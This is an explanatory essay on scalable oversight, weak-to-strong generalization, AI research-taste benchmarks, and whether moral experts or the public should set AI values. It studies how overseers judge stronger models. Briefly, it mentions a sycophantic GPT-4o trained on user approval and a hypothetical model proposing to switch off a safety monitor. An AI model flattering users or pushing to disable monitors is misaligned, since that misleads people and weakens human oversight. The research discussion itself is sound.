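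In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It could outperform its teacher because it had already learned a great deal from reading text, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do. The results were discouraging for preference labels in particular. In predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, plain training on the weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels.

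A computer can calculate the share of the gap closed when the right answers are known, so AI agents can search for better methods by trial and error. In 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic reported on an automated weak-to-strong researcher.

### From lay people to stronger AI

These experiments are meant to tell us about models that outperform everyone, and that inference depends on three premises:

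- Expert answers are close to the truth.
- The gap between lay people and experts resembles the gap between people and stronger AI.
- A method that closes the gap for lay people will also close it for experts.

How well the experts' answers match the truth depends on the task. Fingerprint examiners' declared matches would be accurate enough to use as an answer key, but breast pathologists' readings of atypia would not. Errors that all the experts share are the most harmful. Suppose the experts are wrong about the same 10 of 100 questions, and one oversight strategy always leads lay people to the truth while another always leads them to what the experts believe. Scored against the experts' answers, the first strategy gets 90 percent and the second gets 100, so researchers would adopt the worse one. This could easily happen with language models, because they learn from what experts have written,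 including their mistakes. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing tasks with independent ground truth, such as prints from known fingers, and using the experts only to show how well a skilled person can do.

The resemblance between the two gaps is harder to defend. In the story experiments, judges lacked information, and they could have closed the gap by spending an hour reading the story. Novices who compare fingerprints have both prints in front of them but lack the skill to compare them well. The gap between people and a much stronger model is probably more like this lack of skill. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that debate helped weaker models judge stronger ones when the judge couldn't see the text, but that on other tasks it did not reliably beat having the judge answer directly. A debate experiment with fingerprint novices would be a good next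 test, since giving them a document to read wouldn't close the gap.

The size of the gap in ability also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues fitted curves to the results of four games between models of unequal ability. They used these to calculate how often a chain of models, each overseeing a stronger one, would succeed across a gap of 400 Elo points. A chess player with that lead should win about ten games in eleven. The estimated success rate was 51.7 percent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for the other three games, and it was lower for wider gaps.

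Even if the gaps were alike, a method might work in an experiment and fail in training. The people in the 2022 experiment questioned a model that made mistakes but had not been trained to win them over. A developer who rewards a model for its overseers' approval also rewards it for whatever persuades them, as happened when users' ratings were used to train the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Burns and colleagues add that their strong models had been trained on text by people who knew the right answers, and that no such text will exist for questions no person can answer.

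A failure is easier to interpret than a success. If a method can't help lay people reach reliable answers about tax law, it is unlikely to help experts who face a wider knowledge gap.

### Experts as the yardstick for research proposals

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model at the task. On some tasks they no longer are, so researchers have started to compare models with experts directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), for example, tests whether models can judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. It scores the models against experienced researchers' preferences because nobody knows which proposal is actually better.

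Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 motivating questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Guessing would match about 50 percent of the time.

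| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher was strongly confident afterwards. On a typical pair of proposals, one expert's preference barely predicted another's.

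Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to classify the causes of disagreement. Misreadings, confusing text, ambiguity about the question and ignorance of earlier work accounted for 37 percent of disagreements. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and experiments could eventually settle many of these disagreements. In 21 percent, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment would settle.

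For the benchmark, the team kept only the 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with the benchmark's labels on 77 percent of pairs, or 83 percent of the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals.

The 77 percent measures how often researchers agree, and their accuracy may be higher. If one proposal in each pair is better and researchers err independently, as in the simple model of the lynx and bobcat judges, 77 percent agreement implies that each researcher is right about 87 percent of the time. A model that always identified the better proposal would score only about 87 percent on TASTE, because about 13 percent of the labels would be wrong. If the researchers share errors, their accuracy could be much lower, and we could not tell from the agreement rate.

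The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time. All the others scored within the range expected from guessing. If all 19 had been guessing, there would have been roughly a 40 percent chance that the best one scored 60 percent or more. Luck is a less likely explanation for Fable 5's result, though, because its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it was allowed more reasoning, and it reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

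If the 60 and 69 percent come from the same runs, Fable 5 did worse than guessing on the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question, matching the experts on only about 23 percent of them. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did anyway. When the team removed the question, the models' scores on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Part of the disagreement was therefore about what to judge, and that part tells us little about who judges research better.

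Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a guesser can score anywhere between about 40 and 60 percent, so a score a little below 50 is consistent with guessing. A score well below 40 would show that the model had a consistent view of the proposals that was opposite to the experts' view.

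A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this objection for the researchers, who had 150 minutes for each set of 15 proposals, including discussion, or ten minutes per proposal. A funder would normally spend longer on a four-month project.

### Measured results in place of opinions

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different part of research judgment, the choice of which experiment to run next. It used eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing data to train a language model on. Either the model under test or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent ran the experiments in every attempt. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours, and its score came from how well the final product performed on hidden test data rather than from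 experts' opinions of the choices.

The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main measure compares how much computing each side needed:

Compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach a score / chip hours the model needed to reach it

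If a model reaches in 20 hours a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing they used, has doubled about every 15 months.

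In TasteVal, experts were a baseline to compare models against, rather than the source of the correct answers as they were in TASTE. A model gets credit for proposing an experiment that works, even if every expert would have advised against it. Errors shared by all the experts would lower the baseline without distorting the model's score.

The models won with combinations of known methods. None of the 540 final submissions from 18 models contained a component new to the research literature. Most of the experts' submissions also combined known methods, and 8 percent substantially changed one. The strongest experts were still better at telling real improvements from random variation. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

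Much of the models' success may depend on having a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts could see the scoring method, so 0.54 understates how well the model would compare with them under equal conditions. Four problems are also too few to be sure of the drop. But real research usually lacks such a score, and TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on.

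Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but they mostly failed to pick better questions.

Some researchers have used the behavior of a whole field to judge which research questions are worth choosing. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models on journals' decisions about which papers to publish. These models judged pitches for management research better than human experts did, while eleven leading models without that training barely beat chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers in the same area later published. The proposals matched those papers much less closely than the papers matched one another,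 mainly because the agents did not turn promising directions into the same concrete approaches as the researchers. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how fast they collect citations.

All three measures draw on more people than a panel of ten, but they still reflect what researchers value. A model trained on editors' decisions will learn any prejudice the editors share. Comparing proposals with next year's papers can't distinguish a bad proposal from one that is years ahead of its field, because neither will match any of those papers.

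### When the model and the experts disagree

A model that contradicts an expert may be wrong, or it may have noticed something the expert missed. Which is more likely depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose experts answer yes-or-no questions with 90 percent accuracy, and the model's errors are independent of theirs. If the model's accuracy is q, then

P(model is right, given a disagreement) = 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9(1 − q))

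| Model's true accuracy | Score against experts' answers | Model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 21% |
| 80% | 74% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 97% | 88% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

As the model improves from 90 percent accuracy to perfection, its agreement with the experts rises by only eight percentage points. Over the same range, the chance that the expert is wrong when the two disagree rises from 50 to 100 percent. A developer who kept training the model to match the experts' answers would at that point be teaching it their mistakes.

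The developer doesn't know the model's true accuracy, but can learn whether the model or the experts are more accurate by checking only the items they disagree on, because on the rest they are right or wrong together. If an independent check favors the model in 15 of 20 disagreements, luck is an unlikely explanation, since equally accurate judges would produce a result at least that favorable to the model only about 2 percent of the time. The developer also needs to check a sample of the items they agree on, in case the model has learned the experts' errors.

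The available checks vary by field. A program can verify a mathematical proof, and an experiment can show which of two training methods works better. Where neither is possible, researchers could show experts the model's reasons and see whether they change their minds. As a control, some experts should see equally polished arguments for the answer the model rejected, because a capable model may be able to argue convincingly for anything. If these experts change their minds just as often, researchers have learned that the model is persuasive but not whether it is right.

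Settling the disputes in TASTE would be expensive. The proposals in TASTE are modeled on human ones for four-month projects with one or two researchers and a computing budget of up to $15,000 a month. Carrying out all 50 on those terms would take 200 to 400 months of researchers' time and up to $3 million in computing. AI agents could probably do much of the work for less. Someone would still have to decide which results mattered more, though judging a finished project is easier than predicting how it will turn out.

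Overseers will often have to act before anyone has settled the dispute. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) asks what people should do when a model trained with scalable oversight appears to be misbehaving but may not be. If they always overrule it, they lose the benefit of its greater knowledge, and if they always defer, they aren't overseeing it. One reasonable policy is to decide based on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer can run a cheap experiment that the experts consider pointless, because the result will show who was right. If the model proposes switching off a safety monitor that the experts consider necessary, the developer should leave the monitor on until an independent check supports the proposal.

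## Whether knowing more gives a person more say over values

Two people may agree on every fact about a frightened patient and still disagree about how blunt the doctor should be, and no experiment can settle the question. A developer nevertheless has to choose whose judgments to align an AI to. Two obvious candidates are the public as a whole and people who have thought hard about ethics.

### The case for moral experts

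The argument for letting moral experts decide has three premises: some people judge moral questions better than others, we can identify them, and their better judgment entitles them to decide.

In the mid-twentieth century, many leading philosophers would have denied that some people judge moral questions better than others. A. J. Ayer, for example, thought that moral judgments express attitudes and cannot be true or false. Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, replied that answering moral questions takes work. Someone who wonders whether it is right to eat meat needs to learn how much animals can suffer and how farmers raise them. They must then decide which facts matter, combine them with a moral view, and watch for the bias that comes from liking meat. Singer concluded that people with time and practice in moral argument should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than people with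 neither.

Singer also answers Gilbert Ryle, who held that knowing right from wrong is a matter of caring about it. Singer replies that caring may be enough to make someone honest, but someone who cares can still be unsure what to do when honesty and charity conflict, for example when a rich man overpays them and they could give the extra money to famine relief.

Singer's view is hardest to reconcile with evidence that philosophers' verdicts change with details that should not matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One question asked them to choose between two programs for fighting a disease expected to kill 800 people. The first would save 200 of them for certain. The second had a one in four chance of saving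 everyone and would otherwise save nobody. On this question and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79 percent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the results were stated as deaths, but 32 percent did when the same results were stated as lives saved. The figures for the non-philosophers were 83 and 43 percent.

Each participant read one of two wordings, chosen at random, so at least roughly 47 percent of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other one.

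The order of the questions also affected the answers. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: flipping a switch to send it toward one person, and pushing or dropping one person into its path. Among philosophy professors specializing in ethics, 26 percent rated the two acts the same when the switch came first, and 56 percent when it came second. The shift was smaller among other philosophers, from 42 to 52 percent, though this difference between the groups could be chance. Asking participants to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but did not reduce either effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, had already found order effects of similar size in philosophers and non-philosophers.

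A later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021), tested moral philosophers and lay people on five effects, with slightly more favorable results for the philosophers. One scenario was a version of the disease question, and its wording again swayed both groups. In another, a man on a pier can make noises that divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. Lay people's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, while the philosophers showed no significant effect. But Wiegmann accepted in the discussion that this advantage would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once. Over all five scenarios, the philosophers' bias was smaller than the lay people's, but not significantly so.

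Some of these shifts may be more reasonable than they look. Schwitzgebel and Cushman acknowledge that a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe program more attractive. The experiments also tested quick verdicts, whereas Singer's claim was about people who gather facts and work through arguments. Even participants in the reflection group spent only a minute or two on each case and had no new facts to find, so the results are only weak evidence against his claim. They are more of a problem for a developer who plans to hire ethicists to choose between pairs of replies, because that job consists of quick verdicts. Ethicists would probably be more useful writing out the arguments on each side of a difficult request.

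Even if some people do judge moral questions better, it is hard to know who they are. Researchers can test fingerprint examiners on prints from known fingers, but they have no known correct answers for testing moral judgment. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it. This doesn't settle who the experts are, because philosophers disagree about what moral expertise consists of and have an obvious interest in the answer. *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011) rejects the argument that there can be no moral experts without a clear way to identify them, but still denies that philosophers qualify.

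The best reply is that we can test the parts of moral judgment that Singer lists. We can check whether people know the relevant facts, can state an opposing argument fairly, and give the same answer when a question is reworded. Tests like these would screen out careless judges, but they would not help us choose between two careful people who start from different values.

Singer's own method has the same limit, because skill in argument can expose a conflict between beliefs but doesn't by itself determine which belief has to go. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, describes much of this work as showing people that their beliefs conflict. Most of us think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet we do not condemn people who fail to save a child abroad for about the same money. Someone who sees the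 conflict can start giving, or can decide that it is acceptable to let the child in the pond drown. Singer accepts that the second response is possible.

### What makes you boss?

Estlund (2007) argues in *Democratic Authority* that moral experts would have no right to rule even if we had found them. He calls the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more about surgery than the patient does, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

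Most people never consented to their government, so its power needs some other justification. Estlund requires that this justification be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which excludes people who simply want to dominate others but includes many who are mistaken. Even if the pope knew God's will, that would not justify forcing atheists to follow Catholic doctrine, because a reasonable atheist does not accept that the pope knows it.

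The economist Bryan Caplan was unconvinced when Estlund made the same argument in a 2006 online debate in Cato Unbound. In *The Bossy Majority*, Caplan objected that majorities boss people around too. When voters impose a tariff, they tell consumers what to do, and economists who blocked it would be protecting those consumers. Estlund replied in *On Bosses* that some people can be legitimate bosses, but not merely because they know best. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" seems a much more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us".

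Caplan is right that a majority needs a justification as much as an expert does. Estlund's book offers one that gives knowledge a limited role. If fairness were all that mattered, a government could decide everything by flipping coins, since nobody would have more influence over the result than anyone else. Nobody would accept that, presumably because we expect voters to do better than a coin. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who thinks the jury got it wrong may not free the convict on those grounds alone. The verdict is binding because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth and because people with very different views can accept the procedure. On this account, accuracy is a reason to prefer one procedure to another, but it does not give any individual the right to decide.

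Estlund is writing about states, which can put people in prison. Chatbot users are more like the surgeon's patient if they know whose values the chatbot follows and can easily switch to another. In that case, a company that built a chatbot around the views of five named ethicists would not be ruling anyone. The objection is stronger for people who never chose the system, such as a job applicant whose résumé an employer screens with a model.

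### The case for the majority

The argument for following the majority also has three premises: the people affected should decide, the majority speaks for them, and annotators represent the majority.

People affected by an AI's values have to live with the results, and they often know things about their own lives that no expert does. They may also have a claim to a say in those values that does not depend on what they know. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the developers' own judgments to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. An annotator with authority gives the developer a reason to act even when the developer thinks the annotator is wrong.

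But an AI's replies affect people to very different degrees. If a user wants blunt replies, other users have almost no stake, so the principle that those affected should decide favors letting that user choose. If the user wants help harassing a neighbor, the neighbor has the greatest stake and is almost certainly not in the annotator pool. The principle therefore supports a vote mainly on questions where the replies one person gets affect many others.

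Where a vote is appropriate, majority rule has the advantage of counting everyone equally. People who lose one vote may also win the next, but this doesn't help a group that always loses. Suppose a population votes on 100 questions and splits 60 to 40 every time. If the losers are a different random group on each question, everyone gets their way about 60 times. If the same people lose every time, 60 percent of the population gets its way on all 100 questions and the other 40 percent on none.

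Training can make this worse. A reward model fitted to a 60–40 split scores the majority's reply only about 0.4 points higher, but a language model that learns to maximize that score will give the majority's reply every time, so the minority's 40 percent of the votes has no effect on which reply it gives.

Constitutions protect minorities by preventing a majority from deciding some matters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) applies the views of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that judges should listen less to the majority when minority rights are at stake. It proposes giving AI models higher-order principles for such conflicts. That seems right, but someone has to write the principles and decide which interests count as rights, and in a court experts do this.

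The claim that annotators represent the majority is the weakest part of the argument. According to Coyne, when OpenAI hired labelers for the forerunner of ChatGPT, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. Screening for agreement makes sense if labelers are there to extend the researchers' judgments, which is how OpenAI described the work, but it would be a strange way to choose representatives. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that annotators are typically crowd workers and that Anthropic's were largely white.

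Models' answers can also be closer to some groups' answers than to others'. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, asked 11 language models how many people would agree with each of 400 everyday moral rules, and compared their answers with those of 100 American annotators. All 11 came closest to annotators under 40. Eight came closest to those earning $75,000 to $100,000 and the other three to those earning less than $30,000, so the pattern is less clear for income than for age. The models are now old, and the question was about what other people think. The study does not show that annotators' values caused the pattern.

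Even if a developer recruits a representative group of people, the replies it gives them to choose from also matter. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to ordinary requests, some reflecting religious or traditional values and others secular ones. Preferences varied widely within each country. Nearly all the English replies from 21 language models leaned toward secular values and individual self-expression, and only 41 percent of participants had preferences within the range the models covered.

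If a grieving person wants a reply that draws on their faith but must choose between two secular ones, they will pick the better one, and the dataset will record a preference for a secular reply. More representative annotators would not fix this. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four replies that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent.

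Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially about values, so some recorded preferences may hardly be preferences. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing those annotators may bring the label closer to what people really think, but it may also exclude people who find the question difficult, and it gives the developer some control over the majority's verdict.

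### Experts for facts, the public for values

A natural compromise is to let experts settle the facts and the public settle the values. Coyne proposes a similar division, with different annotators for different kinds of questions. People with relevant knowledge would judge whether a medication dosage is correct. A sample of the community would judge what is offensive. A representative group would decide whether a model should take sides in a political controversy, and the developer would choose the model's tone, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds.

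This works well when questions of fact can be separated from questions of value, but they can't always be, even in a task as factual as comparing fingerprints. An examiner who says "same" has judged both that the prints look alike and that they are alike enough to call a match, and how much is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake.

Let p be the probability that two prints match before anyone examines them, and let L be the likelihood ratio of the examiner's answer. After the answer, the odds of a match are L × p/(1 − p). Declaring a match does less harm on average than not declaring one if

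L × p/(1 − p) × cost of a miss > cost of a false match

which is the same as

L > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false match / cost of a miss)

If a match is as likely as not beforehand and a false match is ten times as bad as a miss, the likelihood ratio needed to declare a match is 10. In the experiment by Robson and colleagues, an expert's "same" had a ratio of 6.5, which would make a match 87 percent likely but is below the threshold. Two independent experts who both said "same" would have a combined ratio of about 42, which is above it. If only one pair in ten matches, the threshold rises to 90, and three independent experts would have to say "same".

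Treating a false fingerprint match as ten times as bad as a missed one resembles the old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That ratio does not come from studying fingerprints, and an examiner has no more authority to set it than anyone else.

Yet examiners' verdicts already reflect a judgment about how much worse a false match is than a miss. In the signal detection model, the best cutoff is c = ln(threshold)/d′. The experts in that experiment had a d′ of 1.92 and a c of +0.22, which corresponds to a threshold of about 1.5. If they expected half the pairs to match, they were answering as if a false match were one and a half times as bad as a miss. If it were ten times as bad, the best c would be 1.2. At that cutoff, they would wrongly match about 1.5 percent of non-matching pairs instead of 12 percent, but would recognize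 only about 40 percent of true matches instead of 77 percent. They may well be stricter in casework, where a mistake has consequences.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgment of this sort whenever they accept a hypothesis. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that they can avoid it by reporting only how probable the hypothesis is. Jeffrey's suggestion is useful to people who collect labels. A pharmacist who marks a reply "unsafe" combines an estimate of the risk with a view about how much risk is acceptable. If the pharmacist instead reports a 2 percent chance of serious harm, somebody else can decide whether that is too much and change the decision later without relabeling anything.

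This does not completely separate facts from values. Experts choose the categories they report in, and an arthritis scale that leaves out some causes of pain has already affected which patients can get surgery. Some disagreements between clinicians, such as those among the psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies, are about what counts as good care.

The public cannot sensibly judge how bad an error is without knowing what it leads to. Someone might think a missed atypia reading is a minor slip until a doctor explains the consequences. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) suggests that philosophers set out the benefits and drawbacks of different theories, so that others can make better-informed choices even if they still disagree about how much weight each drawback deserves. Doctors could do the same for treatments. Experts who do this influence the public's values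 a good deal, but they inform people rather than overrule them.

### Which question to ask the public

A developer who wants to follow public opinion still has to decide what to ask people. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave each of 1,002 American adults one of four versions of a story about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. The table shows how many approved of diverting the train, or of programming a robot to do so.

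| Who was judged | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot by 9 to 10 percentage points, even though people program every robot. Chen and Xie conclude that developers have three possible targets: how people think a human should act, how they think a machine should act, and how they think a designer should program a machine.

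The evidence that the three differ is mixed. Approval was about 8 points lower for the engineers than for the repairman on both questions, but those gaps were borderline (p = 0.050 and 0.058). There is stronger evidence that mentioning the engineers affected judgments of the robot. Even so, a majority approved in all four versions, so a developer who used the majority label would get the same answer from each.

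Chen and Xie suggest that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, or that people dislike leaving such a decision to a machine. Either would be a sensible reason to judge the cases differently. But the result might also be a framing effect like those that swayed the philosophers, since mentioning the engineers changes nothing about the train. Researchers could test this by telling every participant that the same choice will apply in all future accidents. If the gap disappeared, people were probably objecting to the standing rule.

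Participants who knew more about AI did not answer differently from the others, and the mention of engineers affected them about as much as it affected everyone else. In this case, counting only the answers of people who understand the technology would probably not have changed the result.

### Living with disagreement

About three in ten participants thought that nobody should divert the train, and further polling is unlikely to change their minds. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than try to find the one true morality. This proposal is close to Estlund's condition, and it doesn't require developers to identify moral experts. It is less helpful in a case like the mine train, where people may accept the same general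 principles and still disagree about what to do.

Other researchers want the model to reflect the disagreement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three ways of doing this that Sorensen and colleagues proposed. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, which they call Overton pluralism. It could adopt whichever perspective it is steered toward, or give each answer as often as people in some population do.

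All three approaches are easier for a system that talks than for one that acts. A chatbot can explain why some people would divert the train and others would not, but a robot at the switch has to choose one. If it copied the distribution of opinion, it would divert the train about three times in four, more or less at random, and it is hard to imagine anyone on either side wanting that. Letting users steer the system works well for private matters, such as how religious a letter of condolence should be, but much less well for requests that could hurt someone else, because the person steering is not the person at risk.

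Developers have also asked the public directly. For an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the American public had proposed and voted on. This gave ordinary people a say over general rules instead of individual replies. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the resulting constitution left out the values of one group, known as Group B. The organizers consulted this minority but used a procedure that did not count its distinctive views.

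A different procedure might have kept them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) notes that the choices of participants, questions and voting rule each affect whose values a system ends up with. The developer usually makes all three choices.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) also distinguishes between advisory and binding public input. A company that consults people but keeps the final say is treating their answers as evidence about public opinion. That can improve the product, but it gives the public no authority. To share some authority, the company would have to announce beforehand which questions the public will decide, and then follow the public's answers even when it dislikes them.
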